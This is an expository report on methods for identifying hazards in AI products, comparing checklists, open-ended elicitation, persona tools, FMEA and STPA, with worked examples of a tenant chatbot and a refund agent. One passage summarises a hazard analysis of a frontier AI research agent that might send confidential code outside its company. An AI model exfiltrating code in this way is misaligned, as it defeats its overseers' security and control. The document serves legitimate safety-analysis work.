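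The comparison between AI LEGO and the shared document is harder to interpret because both the reviewers' questions and the plans they read were different. The AI LEGO plans were clearer because the tool had guided the developers who wrote them. Several reviewers complained about jargon or inconsistent structure in the shared documents, but none did about AI LEGO. Reviewers probably found some of the extra problems with AI LEGO because they understood the product better. Comparing the two versions of the tool gives a better estimate of the effect of personas, because developers drafted the plans the same way for both. Based on that comparison, personas added about two problems per reviewer.

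Only 12 people in the AI LEGO study were reviewers, enough to reliably detect only fairly large effects, so the study may have missed a modest effect of personas on severity. Wu and colleagues adapted the products from real AI incidents, so a harder test would be to count how many reviewers foresaw the harm that actually happened.

The study of *Privy* has the most independent ratings, because thirteen outside privacy experts judged the reports without knowing which version had produced them. But there was no group without a tool, so the study can't show whether the template itself helps. The AI version also drafts a description of each type of risk, and the experts rated its reports as clearer, so part of its advantage may come from GPT-4.1's writing. Participants found the two versions about equally useful and easy to use, although the experts saw a clear gap in quality. A company therefore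 can't tell from reviewers' opinions of a new form whether it helps them find better hazards.

### What low agreement does to claims about quality

To judge whether a tool helps people find better hazards, someone has to rate the hazards. In the Farsight study, seven people with responsible AI experience, including four of the paper's authors, scored 989 harms for likelihood and severity, with three raters for each harm. Wang and colleagues measured the raters' agreement with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The average was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For example, one participant suggested that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation. On a four-point scale, the three raters gave this harm 1, 4 and 3 for likelihood, and 1, 3 and 4 for severity.

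Averaging the three scores helps only a little. If we treat kappa as a rough measure of a single rater's reliability, *r*, the standard formula for the reliability of the average of three raters is 3*r* / (1 + 2*r*). This formula gives about 0.33 for likelihood and 0.23 for severity, where 1 would mean that disagreement between raters added no noise.

Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between the tools in the rated likelihood or severity of harms, and concluded that the quality of the harms stayed consistent. The ratings are too noisy to support that conclusion, because a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed. The finding that people listed more harms is sounder because it doesn't depend on the raters, but a count gives a far-fetched harm the same weight as a grave one. The researchers call the ratings an initial step and say that nobody should use them as the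 only evidence for the tool.

Raters agreed more in the AI LEGO study, where kappa was 0.64 for likelihood and 0.51 for severity before they discussed their differences. Both raters had co-written the paper, though they did not know which tool had produced each harm. Both were also graduate students who had worked on responsible AI, and two people with such similar backgrounds could agree and still misjudge how much a harm would matter to, say, a warehouse worker.

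Wang and colleagues doubt that more or better raters would remove the disagreement, because people's own experience affects which harms they consider likely or severe. They suggest asking people the product might affect. One reviewer's severity score is therefore a weak reason for a company to drop a hazard from its list. Several reviewers could score the hazard separately and write down why they disagree before anyone averages the scores.

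### Choosing what to build

A team can also use a design review to choose between concepts before it commits to one. Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *AI Mismatches*, propose looking for a gap between how well a system would have to perform to be useful and safe, and how well it realistically could. The team places each concept on seven grids, each with three rows and three columns. Three of the grids cover the main judgements:

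- whether the system would perform well enough to be worth having;
- whether it would perform worse for some groups, and how much that matters;
- how common its errors would be, and how severe their consequences.

The other four help with these judgements by covering data quality, important facts the model can't observe, how many errors users expect and will tolerate, and how easily someone can detect and correct those errors.

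In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for example, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool predicts whether a child will enter foster care, to help child welfare workers decide whether to investigate a report of mistreatment. An error could separate a family unjustly or leave a child in danger, so the tool needs excellent performance. But it relies on patchy public records in which poor and minority families are over-represented. After heavy criticism of the tool, the county tried a different concept called Hello Baby, which makes a similar prediction from similar records but uses it to offer support to parents of newborns. Families can refuse, and basic services are open to everyone, so moderate performance is good enough.

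Saxena and colleagues developed the grids from 774 cases, of which only 261 were cases of harm, 449 were industry case studies and 64 were widely used applications. They then demonstrated the grids on pairs of systems whose outcomes they already knew, and got feedback from about 20 academics, five data scientists and three designers. This evidence shows that the grids can help explain past failures, but not that a team would put a new concept in the right square, which requires a realistic estimate of what a model can do. In interviews that Wu and colleagues held before building AI LEGO, one participant said, "My PM often overestimates what the model can achieve."

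Saxena and colleagues excluded intentional misuse, such as deepfake pornography and identity theft, from their method because they wanted to study systems that cause harm when people use them as intended. Software that clones voices perfectly might therefore look safe on the performance grids, even though its accuracy makes it valuable to a fraudster. A design method can leave out a whole class of hazards, as a compliance form can, and a team that uses the grids would need to consider misuse separately.

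### Imagined harms are hard to defend

A product manager can dismiss an imagined harm as unrealistic, and even people who are trying to find harms disagree about which ones are worth considering. Farsight suggested that scammers might use a maths tutor to explain investment schemes to their victims. Some participants found this relevant, while others thought it too unlikely to be useful. They also disagreed about whether pupils who feel left behind without the tutor suffer a harm that the developer should consider. Reviewers already struggle to get support for addressing harms that carry no legal risk, and their case is even weaker when they can't identify a victim.

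Participants in Wang and colleagues' Farsight study rated the panel of incident reports lower than the tool's other features. Some said the reports had little to do with their prompts or took too long to read. However, these participants were trying to think of harms. Incident reports might be more useful later, when a reviewer has to persuade a manager, since nobody can call a harm unrealistic if it has already happened. The study didn't test this use.

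The fake headlines persuaded a team in the one case that a practitioner described. However, they suit harms that would embarrass the company better than gradual ones, such as a slow loss of skill among maths pupils. Results from user tests are harder to dismiss because the team can see a real person misunderstanding the product, but the tests require a working prototype or a good imitation of one.

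### Results depend on who takes part

One Farsight participant noticed that they had begun from "a very American-centric point of view" and had not thought of governments using the feature to monitor phones. Similarly, a practitioner in the interview study by Wang and colleagues warned that people can build their own beliefs into the prompts they write to test a model. This practitioner collected example prompts from many people and removed any that were too similar.

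Personas have the best experimental support of any remedy. Reviewers in the AI LEGO study found two extra problems per person, and eight of the 12 named personas as the main reason they did better. One designer said the personas raised less obvious subjects, such as labour markets, but worried that AI had written everything and could not tell which harms were true or important without separate research. Wu and colleagues warn that the personas may repeat common assumptions and are unlikely to reveal problems that people know from their own lives. GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, and a newer one might write more convincing personas, which could make it even more tempting to skip talking to real people.

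People from outside the company can supply some of that experience. In the interview study, practitioners recruited test users who differed in age, ethnic background and familiarity with technology. One practitioner's team matched interviewers to participants by race or ethnicity, because people don't always feel comfortable discussing unfairness with someone who may never have experienced it. Some of the responsible AI experts wanted users involved throughout development, including in deciding what counts as a failure.

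The case for including outside participants rests on these accounts. None of the three experiments compared the hazards a team found with and without outside participants. Taking part can also harm people, because the model they test may produce abusive text. And someone who sees a product only as a prototype has little say in whether the company should build it.

### Legal duties can drop out

A team that imagines how a maths tutor might affect pupils could easily forget to check whether the law requires a parent's consent to store the pupils' answers. The three experiments measured harms, not whether participants identified the relevant laws, so they can't show how often this happens. One participant in the study of *Privy* referred to an existing legal procedure when suggesting that users be able to request their data. Someone who had never heard of the procedure would be less likely to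 think of the idea.

A separate compliance review can catch such duties, especially if its reviewers can use the design team's list of possible uses to decide which rules to check. If the team has noted that employers might screen applicants with a classifier intended for social media, a lawyer can check anti-discrimination law before a customer uses it that way.

### Findings may bind nobody

The user-experience practitioners in the interview study had little power to change a project. They tried to appear supportive so that colleagues would not see them as a "blocker". One described telling teams what could go wrong and strongly advising them to act, but letting them decide. The experts had more authority and could sometimes block a release, but many said they worked mostly with teams that had asked for their help.

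People who find hazards they can't fix may also become discouraged. One Farsight participant felt anxious after learning about misuses that they could do little to stop. Another thought that people have a limited "empathy quota", and that warnings without remedies might use it up at the expense of more effective work. *Privy* addresses a similar concern by having users write a plan to reduce each risk, which goes into a report they can share. Experts rated the AI-assisted plans as better starting points for a product team than the template plans (4.69 versus 3.42 out of six). But even a good plan needs someone to agree to carry it out. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that developers don't always accept their colleagues' findings, although their tool assumes that they will.

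A company could make the review binding by refusing to fund a concept until a manager has responded to each hazard. However, one of the experts in the interview study thought that teams change their beliefs and behaviour more readily when the interest comes from them than when someone imposes it. A team also has a reason to name fewer hazards if each one can delay its own project. To reduce that pressure, the company could hold the imaginative session without the person who approves the funding and have someone outside the team write up the list.

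## Choosing between a checklist and an open question

Whoever sets up a review, for compliance or for design, has to decide how many hazards to list for the reviewers in advance. A checklist is a fixed list of items that reviewers must answer or tick. In open-ended elicitation, reviewers name hazards without being given any categories. Suppose a company is reviewing a chatbot that helps tenants write to their landlords. Reviewers with a checklist might have to answer whether the chatbot stores addresses, cites laws that don't exist or works badly in Spanish. Reviewers with an open question would have to say who the chatbot could hurt, and how.

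Checklists help because people tend to judge a risk by how easily they can recall or imagine it, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe studies in which students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how many Americans died from each of 41 causes. They thought accidents killed about as many people as diseases, which actually killed about 15 times as many. Two newspapers on opposite coasts had a similar slant, publishing more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. Reviewers who get only an open question about the tenants' chatbot might likewise think first of a scandal they have read about. A checklist item about Spanish would remind them of a duller problem, and every team using the list would have to consider it.

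Reviewers who use a checklist may assume it is complete and give little thought to anything it leaves out. The best-known experiments on this are decades old and concern cars and software documents.

### What people miss when a list is incomplete

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012) reprints an experiment, first published in 1978, in which people examined a tree for a car that fails to start. The full version had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh called "All Other Problems". Some participants received a tree with three of the named branches missing. Everyone's instructions included a warning that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

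Participants then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused. Anyone who noticed the missing branches should have added those branches' share to "All Other Problems". Slovic and colleagues calculated that share from the answers of people who saw the full tree.

| Participants | Missing branches | Share given to "other" | Share if they had noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | |
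| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. The mechanics did a little better than that description implies, moving about 41% of the missing share into "other", compared with 16% for students who saw the same tree. The groups were small, so the difference is uncertain, but even if expertise helped, the mechanics still overlooked more than half of what was missing.

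In a second study, people who saw an incomplete tree also thought cars were less likely to fail to start. A reviewer with a short checklist might similarly conclude that a product is safer than it is. Fischhoff and colleagues found that adding detail to the tree had only small effects, but that people gave a branch more importance when it was split in two. A form with six questions about privacy and one about discrimination could therefore make privacy look like the larger problem.

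Participants divided up percentages and did not have to name causes. They gave too little weight to missing causes, but some might have named the ignition if asked what else could go wrong. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for the low weights. The missing causes may not come to mind (availability), people may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). Extra prompts on a review form could help reviewers who can't think of a hazard, but reviewers who trust the form too much need a reason to doubt it.

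### Three ways to read a specification

Programmers often work from a requirements specification, a document that describes what the software must do. Before they start, reviewers read it for faults, such as missing functions or contradictory rules. In *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) compared three ways of finding these faults with 48 graduate students. Teams of three inspected specifications for a water-level monitor, which had 42 known faults, and a car's cruise control, which had 26. Each reader had up to two hours per document before the team met.

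Some teams had little guidance beyond a list of fault categories. Others also had a checklist of detailed questions from several industrial checklists. In the remaining teams, each member followed a different "scenario", a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault. The teams with scenarios found more faults than either of the other groups, and the teams with the checklist did no better than those with only the categories.

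In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies. On average, teams found 38% of the known faults with scenarios, about 26% with categories alone and 16% with the checklist. The paper reports in its results that the checklist did significantly worse than categories alone, but concludes only that it was "no more effective". The weaker claim is safer because each average comes from only four team inspections.

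Porter and Votta argue that checklist questions are often too general and don't give reviewers a concrete way to answer them. One of their examples is "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" With a scenario, the reviewer might instead find a function that uses a particular value and check it. For the tenants' chatbot, "Is the system fair?" is too general in the same way. A more concrete procedure could have the reviewer enter the same complaint in standard English and in a dialect, then compare the two letters.

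Other researchers repeated the comparison with the same two specifications and got mixed results. In an experiment at the University of Bari, Lanubile and Visaggio found no advantage for scenarios (*A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, 1997). Regnell, Runeson and Thelin summarise that experiment and others at Strathclyde and Linköping in *Are the perspectives really different?* (2000).

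| Experiment | Participants | Did checklists beat less guided reading? | Did scenarios beat the alternatives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porter and colleagues | 48 students | No | Yes |
| Porter and Votta | 18 professionals | No | Yes |
| Lanubile and Visaggio | 30 at a university | No | No |
| Strathclyde | 50 at a university | Not tested | On one of two documents |
| Linköping | 24 at a university | Not tested | No |

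According to Regnell and colleagues, a later analysis of all five experiments found that the effects differed too much to treat as one result. It gave two possible explanations, that participants in the two American experiments knew the specifications' notation better and that Americans were more used to cruise control. The second explanation fits poorly with the Strathclyde result, because scenarios helped there on the cruise-control document but not on the other. The evidence against the general checklist is more consistent, since the checklist did no better than less guided reading in any of the three experiments that compared them.

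In the original experiment, however, scenario readers found more of the faults they were looking for than readers using the other methods did, and about as many of the other faults. These experiments therefore don't show that a narrow assignment makes people miss everything else. That gives some support to lists and procedures, although the readers had the whole document and could notice other faults as they read.

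### Whether different roles find different faults

A related method gives each reader a point of view, such as a user's, designer's or tester's. In three of the experiments that Regnell and colleagues summarise, at NASA, Kaiserslautern and Maryland, this method outperformed unguided reading, at least on general documents. At NASA, individual readers did not do significantly better with it on the agency's own kind of document. At Maryland, the benefit was clear among people with low or medium experience but not among the most experienced.

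The method assumes that people with different roles find different faults. Regnell and colleagues tested this with 30 students, ten each playing a designer, a tester or a user. The three groups didn't differ significantly in how many faults they found, how quickly they found them or which ones. A company could therefore ask three engineers to think as a tenant, a landlord and a lawyer and still get three similar lists. The students were only playing roles, so real tenants might well find different faults.

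Step-by-step instructions may matter less than a narrow assignment. In *Assessing the Impact of Active Guidance for Defect Detection*, Lanubile and Calefato (2004) gave 43 graduate students either scenarios or focused checklists, both written for a particular point of view. They found no evidence that the scenarios' extra guidance made readers more effective or efficient, and readers accepted the focused checklists more readily. In an experiment at Trondheim, more detailed instructions for reading from a point of view made people slower and led them to suggest fewer possible faults, with no gain in the share of real ones they found. These results favour a short list for each reviewer over either a long manual or one long list for everyone.

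### Penalties can change the question

Checklists often come with consequences, such as a meeting with the compliance team for anyone who leaves an item blank. Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning systems, decision frames, and cooperation*, ran three studies of how surveillance and penalties affect cooperation. In the first two, people cooperated less under a weak system of penalties than under none. The second suggested that this happened because the penalties led people to see the choice as a business decision instead of an ethical one. The third supported the idea that how people see the decision affects whether they consider how strong the penalty is.

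A product manager might react the same way to a form. If the only penalty for ignoring a fairness problem is a half-hour meeting, the manager may weigh that against a two-week delay and ignore the problem. Without the penalty, the manager might have asked whether it was right to release a chatbot that writes weaker letters for some tenants.

This is an analogy, because Tenbrunsel and Messick studied cooperation, not product reviews. They also compared weak penalties with none, so their finding is no reason to deny a reviewer real power to delay a launch. A company that wants to enforce a checklist would do better to set a serious penalty for skipping any of a few important items than a trivial one for every blank box.

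### Fairness checklists for AI

Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) designed an AI fairness checklist with 48 practitioners, which they describe in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*. They concluded that a checklist could turn informal habits into a regular process and give more power to people already raising fairness concerns. They also warned that people could misuse a checklist that didn't fit practitioners' needs, and that a company's culture could affect whether it worked.

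These benefits differ from the ones the inspection experiments measured. Suppose an engineer has worried for months that the tenants' chatbot handles Spanish badly. A checklist item wouldn't tell the engineer anything new, but it would give them an occasion to raise the problem and oblige a manager to respond. The readers in Porter and colleagues' experiment had no manager to persuade, so that kind of experiment would miss this benefit.

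A general list still has to fit the product. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (2024), Madaio and colleagues interviewed 13 practitioners from seven organisations about adapting the fairness checklist to their systems. Adapting it created extra work and disagreements over who was responsible for that work, but it also let people argue about values and could help them develop a shared language for fairness. A company that fills in every item centrally saves its teams the work but may lose those discussions.

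Neither study measured whether people find more hazards with a checklist than with an open question. The more recent AI LEGO and *Privy* experiments couldn't test this either, because every group in both had some structure to follow. In the Farsight experiment, the plain guide changed where participants started but barely changed how many harms they listed unaided. This suggests that a list can change what people think about without making them name more hazards.

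### From faults in documents to harms in society

Porter and colleagues had a list of known faults for each document, so they could calculate what share of them each team found. Nobody has such a list for the tenants' chatbot. Raters in the Farsight study often disagreed about how likely or severe the harms were. If people also disagreed about what counts as a harm, it would be hard to score a checklist in the same way.

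The search is also different. A patient reader can find a contradiction between two requirements because both are on the page. But a reviewer who has never rented a home could read the chatbot's plans many times without thinking that a landlord might punish a tenant for sending a legalistic letter. Procedures for checking a document would probably help least with hazards like this. They should help more with hazards that reviewers can find by testing the system, such as worse letters in one dialect.

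The fault-tree result seems more likely to apply to AI. Most drivers have some idea why cars fail to start, and mechanics see it regularly, yet both groups gave too little weight to causes missing from the tree. Reviewers of a new kind of AI product have less experience, so they may be even less likely to notice a gap in a list. The experiments can't show how large this effect would be for social harms.

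Porter and Votta acknowledge that the specifications in their inspection study were shorter than industrial ones and used a formal notation that was not standard practice. But even with the best method, the professionals found only 38% of the known faults in documents of 24 and 31 pages, so it would be optimistic to expect one pass through an AI checklist to do much better.

### Open question first, then the list

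The fault-tree experiment gives a reason to ask an open question before showing the checklist. People who have seen a list may give too little weight to anything it leaves out. Porter and Votta took a similar precaution in their experiment. They never let a team use a less structured method after scenarios, in case the scenarios changed how its members read, but they didn't test whether the order made a difference.

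An open question alone isn't enough for hazards that reviewers have never heard of. Someone who doesn't know that an attacker can reconstruct personal data from a trained model won't mention it. The reviewer could therefore answer the open question, work through the checklist, and then add to the first answer. The company should save the first answer before showing the checklist, so that it can see which hazards reviewers added only after reading the list and which ones they named that the list omits. If it randomly gave half its reviewers the checklist first, it could also test whether the order affects which hazards they find.

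### Individual answers before a meeting

The evidence is stronger for collecting individual answers. In four of the inspection experiments, at Maryland, Lucent, Bari and Strathclyde, team meetings did not produce a net increase in the share of faults found. At Lucent, teams found new faults in meetings equal to 5.0% of the known total, but left out another 6.7% that a member had already found. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues may have talked that member out of reporting a fault, or that the member may have forgotten it or been unable to reconstruct it. They held their meetings a day or two after the reading, and note that companies often wait a week or two, which could make forgetting worse.

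A company can avoid these losses by having reviewers submit their lists separately and keeping every item on the combined list until someone records a reason to remove it. As Regnell and colleagues point out, meetings can still help people share expertise, reach agreement and make decisions. Meetings might also help more with finding social harms than with finding faults in a document, because one reviewer's experience as a tenant could prompt a colleague to think of another harm. We can't tell from the inspection experiments whether that happens.

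### Yes/no boxes and free text

A yes/no item suits a requirement that someone can check, such as whether the chatbot deletes addresses after 30 days. It works less well for a question like "Have you considered harms to vulnerable tenants?", because a team can truthfully tick "yes" after a minute's thought. If the team instead has to write down which tenants it considered and what could happen to them, the next reader has something to question. None of the inspection experiments isolated the effect of the answer format, so this advice is based on reasoning.

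A tick on a checklist is also weak evidence, even when the reviewer is confident. In one of the studies that Slovic and colleagues describe, people chose which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they put the odds at 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time, rather than the 99% those odds imply. A form could ask for a link to a test result beside each "yes" so that a colleague could check the answer.

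Small changes in a question's wording can produce very different estimates. Slovic and colleagues report an experiment by Fischhoff and MacGregor in which four groups estimated how deadly various conditions were. One group estimated how many of every 100,000 people who have a heart attack die, and their average answer was about 13,000. Another group estimated how many people survive for each one who dies, and their answers worked out to only 131 deaths per 100,000. The true figure was 16,250. If an AI review asks for the likelihood of a harm, every reviewer should get the same question in the same units, and nobody should compare the answers with those from a differently worded form.

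### Getting people to use "anything else"

Checklists usually end with a box labelled "Any other risks?" The fault tree had the same kind of item, along with an explicit warning that the list was probably incomplete, but people still gave that item too little weight. A stronger warning therefore seems unlikely to help much.

Fischhoff and colleagues' finding about divided branches suggests another approach. If people give more weight to a category when they see it in pieces, a form could replace the single box with several narrower questions. Slovic and colleagues list common ways in which experts overlook dangers, and some of these would work well as prompts for the tenants' chatbot:

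- What mistakes could tenants or our own staff make when they use it?
- What damage could build up too slowly for anyone to notice?
- Could a safeguard make people careless, as dams and levees have encouraged building on flood plains?
- What one failure could disable several safeguards at once, as a single fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant damaged all five emergency cooling systems?

The fault-tree experiment measured how much importance people gave to a branch, not how much they wrote, so a company should test the narrower questions before relying on them. It could give half its reviewers the single box and half the narrower questions, then count the distinct hazards each group reports that match no other item on the form. Requiring at least one answer would probably fill more boxes, but some reviewers would write anything to get past the question. Letting them write "none found" and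 say what they checked may be better.

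## Tracing hazards through the whole system

Some safety engineering methods fall between a checklist and an open question. Analysts describe how a system works, break the description into pieces and ask the same few questions about each one. They know the questions in advance, but the hazards they find depend on the product. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the pieces are parts of the system or steps of a process, and analysts ask how each could fail. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the pieces are the instructions that pass between people, teams and machines, and analysts ask when each could be unsafe.

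Suppose an online shop is about to launch a customer-service agent that reads account records and issues refunds. A customer logs in and describes a problem. The agent looks up the order, applies the shop's refund policy and pays ordinary claims of up to £100. It passes larger or unusual claims to the support staff. A payment system sends the money, and a product manager gets a weekly report on how many claims came in and how quickly customers got an answer. The shop, its hazards and its scores are fictional. They illustrate the methods and are not evidence that one works better than another.

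A short compliance list for this agent might have four questions:

- Does the agent read only the records of the customer who has logged in?
- Does the shop delete chat logs after 90 days?
- Does the agent tell customers that they are talking to software?
- Does a person approve every refund above £100?

If the shop's backups keep chat logs for a year, reviewers with this list will find the breach quickly. But none of the four questions covers a customer who never gets a refund the shop owes.

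### FMEA: how each step could fail

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, set out the usual procedure. Analysts list the steps of a process, then write down how each step could fail, what effect the failure would have, what could cause it and how anyone would notice. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for occurrence (how likely it is) and for detection. A detection score of 10 means that people are least likely to catch the failure. Multiplying the scores gives a risk priority number:

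risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

The result lies between 1 and 1,000, and the team prioritizes the failures with the highest numbers. A team that reads the detection scale backwards will rank the failures that are hardest to detect too low.

| Step | Possible failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the account | The agent opens another customer's record | 8 | 2 | 6 | 96 |
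| Apply the policy | The agent refuses a refund the shop owes | 5 | 5 | 8 | 200 |
| Send the money | The payment system pays a claim twice | 4 | 3 | 2 | 24 |

The wrongly refused refund ranks highest, although opening the wrong record would be more serious. The team expects wrong refusals to be more common and harder to notice, because customers have no reason to complain if they believe the agent. Staff could recheck a sample of refusals each week. If this lowered the detection score from 8 to 3, the risk priority number would fall to 75.

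### STPA: who controls what, and when

STPA has four steps. Analysts start with the losses people want to avoid. Here, customers could lose money they are owed, strangers could see private records, and the shop could pay out money it doesn't owe. The analysts then name hazards that could lead to those losses, such as a customer with a valid claim being unable to get a refund.

Next, the analysts draw a diagram of who controls what. The product manager sets the refund policy for the agent and the staff, who both send instructions to the payment system. Downward arrows show these instructions, called control actions, and upward arrows show feedback, such as the weekly report. The analysts also note each person's or program's assumptions about what it controls, because a wrong assumption can lead to an unsafe decision.

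The third step is to go through the control actions and ask whether each could be unsafe in any of four standard ways.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example from the shop |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes the action when the situation calls for it | The agent doesn't pass an unusual claim to staff |
| Someone takes the action when it is wrong or harmful | The agent pays a refund that the shop doesn't owe |
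| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Staff approve a refund after the last date for paying it |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | Staff freeze an account for a fraud check and leave it frozen after clearing the customer |

Finally, analysts write scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could happen. They consider faulty software, wrong assumptions, missing feedback and instructions that never arrive. The team can then turn each scenario into a requirement for the product or for the people who run it.

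### A hazard with no faulty part

The late approval in the table could happen even if everything worked as specified. Suppose the payment system accepts refunds until 30 days after delivery. A customer makes an unusual claim on day 27. The agent correctly says the claim is in time and passes it to the staff, who have five working days to respond. They approve it on day 32, within their target, but the payment system rejects the refund because the 30 days have passed. The customer gets nothing, and the weekly report records the claim as answered on time.

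The compliance list has no question about this. Someone doing an FMEA could also miss it, because the agent, the staff and the payment system all do what their specifications require. A careful FMEA analyst might still write down "the payment comes too late" as a failure, but STPA analysts are more likely to think of it because they have to ask about the timing of every instruction.

Their scenarios would then show the causes. The payment system counts the days until payment, when it should count the days until the claim. The staff can't see the deadline, and the manager's report leaves out rejected payments. The shop can fix all of this without changing the AI model, and testing the model alone would not have revealed the problem.

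### What analysts have found in AI systems

Rismani and colleagues used both methods on text-to-image models, which turn a written description into a picture. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who had worked on such models. They then examined three stages: preparing the training data, combining a model with safety filters in a product, and a film-maker's use of the product to plan a video. One researcher led all six analyses and spent 10 to 12 hours on each.

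Across the three stages, the FMEAs produced 47 possible failures and the STPAs produced 47 unsafe control actions. The equal totals mean little, because the researchers wanted the lists to be illustrative rather than complete. Some findings overlapped. With both methods, the analyst noticed that a filter meant to remove non-English text from the training data might also remove new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, so the product could fail to recognise words that artists from those groups use.

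Late handovers between teams came up only in the STPA. The responsible AI team might send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use. At the next stage, the diagram showed that the product team never saw the filter's results on finished images, so it could set the model's limits wrongly without finding out.

This difference is probably due largely to what each description contained. The FMEA of the training data covered six filtering steps, none of which was a handover, while the STPA diagram included both teams. The FMEA listed a missing requirement as one reason sensitive data might get through. If its steps had included "send the requirements", the analyst might well have thought of late requirements too. This is also a single case, and one person led both analyses, so ideas could have carried over from one to the other.

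Rismani and colleagues later adapted STPA to AI in guidelines called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), first published in 2024. They worked from three cases: image generators again, an algorithm that sets insulin doses, and a system in the Netherlands that warns doctors about sepsis in premature babies. Analysts using PHASE consider harms such as loss of privacy and diversity as well as death and injury. They also look for hazards that appear when a model changes after release but its safeguards stay the same.

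In PHASE, a system's place in the diagram can depend on how people use it. The sepsis system is meant to advise doctors. If a hospital required doctors to act on every alert, the system would in effect control them, and analysts would draw it above the doctors.

The sepsis case also has a hazard like the late refund. The model could pass an audit of its accuracy and fairness, yet a doctor who misreads an alert or trusts it too much could still misdiagnose a baby. The researchers inferred this by analysis and don't report a real audit that missed such a hazard. They improved the guidelines with feedback from graduate students and workshops, but the three cases don't show whether people find more hazards with PHASE than with another method.

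Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied STPA to the most capable AI models. The example was an agent that helps with research inside an AI company and might try to send confidential code outside. Mylius started from a list of 18 hazards, chose one and wrote scenarios for four of the unsafe control actions that could lead to it. The causes were of several kinds:

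- organisational, such as security staff who lack the authority to enforce a decision;
- operational, such as deadlines that conflict with security;
- human, such as wrong assumptions about how reliable a reviewer is;
- technical, such as a software bug;
- missing feedback, such as having no way to confirm that an instruction worked.

Some of these causes were missing from the published safety case that Mylius used as a starting point, though it was never meant to be complete. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might lead to similar findings. The paper has no comparison group, so we can't tell how many of the same causes a few experts would have named in an afternoon's discussion. According to Mylius, AI companies were identifying hazards in roughly that way at the time, with safety frameworks that mentioned workshops and expert discussions but didn't describe a systematic method.

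### A controlled comparison

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA, FMEA and fault trees, which analysts build by working back from a known failure. They randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, most of whom had little experience of safety analysis, into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and a collision warning system for aircraft. For each method, the group had two hours of training and two hours of work, and wrote a joint list of safety requirements for the software.

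| Average of three group reports | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all the requirements reported | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of all the types of requirement reported | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time taken | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

Students listed about a third more requirements with STPA than with FMEA, and took about a quarter more time. The differences in effectiveness were statistically significant, as was the extra time STPA took. The students found the three methods about equally easy to use and understand.

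Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure "recall", which normally means the share of real problems found. Unlike the experiments on checklists, their study had no list of correct requirements. They divided each group's total by the combined total for all three groups on the same system, which is why the percentages in the first row add up to 100. The measure therefore compares the lengths of the groups' lists. A group could raise its score by splitting one requirement into two or adding a trivial one.

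The range of types is a better measure of whether a method helps people find different hazards, and by that measure STPA's lead over FMEA is much smaller. Part of that lead may come from the scoring, because the researchers took their types partly from a NASA guidebook and partly from a classification by Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA. Each average also comes from only three reports.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner knew of no earlier controlled experiment that compared these three methods, but they describe some that compared different kinds of fault tree. In one, by Jung and colleagues, seven academics and later eleven people from industry tried a version that builds the tree from separate components, which seemed promising for employees with little experience. They also summarise a case study in which Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes. Leveson's team found hazards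 that a standard aviation process, which includes both FMEA and fault trees, had omitted, especially ones involving software, people and operations.

None of these comparisons involved AI or harms such as discrimination. They give some reason to expect people to find more with STPA than with FMEA if they have time for it, but they can't show how much more an AI company would find.

### Scores without failure rates

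An engineer scoring how likely a brake part is to fail may have years of failure records to consult, but a team assessing a new AI product often has to guess how likely a harm is. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 30 people at six companies who assess the social and ethical risks of AI. One interviewee, a researcher, said of such risks that "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely".

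A small change in a guessed score can reorder the failures in an FMEA. If the shop's team raised the occurrence score for opening the wrong record from 2 to 5, that failure's risk priority number would rise from 96 to 240, moving it above the wrongly refused refund to the top of the table. Multiplying the scores can also hide a severe failure. One with scores of 10, 1 and 2 for severity, occurrence and detection gets 20, the same as one with scores of 2, 5 and 2. The team should therefore look at every failure with a high severity score, whatever its risk priority number. After launch, it can replace some guesses with counts, for example from the weekly recheck of refusals.

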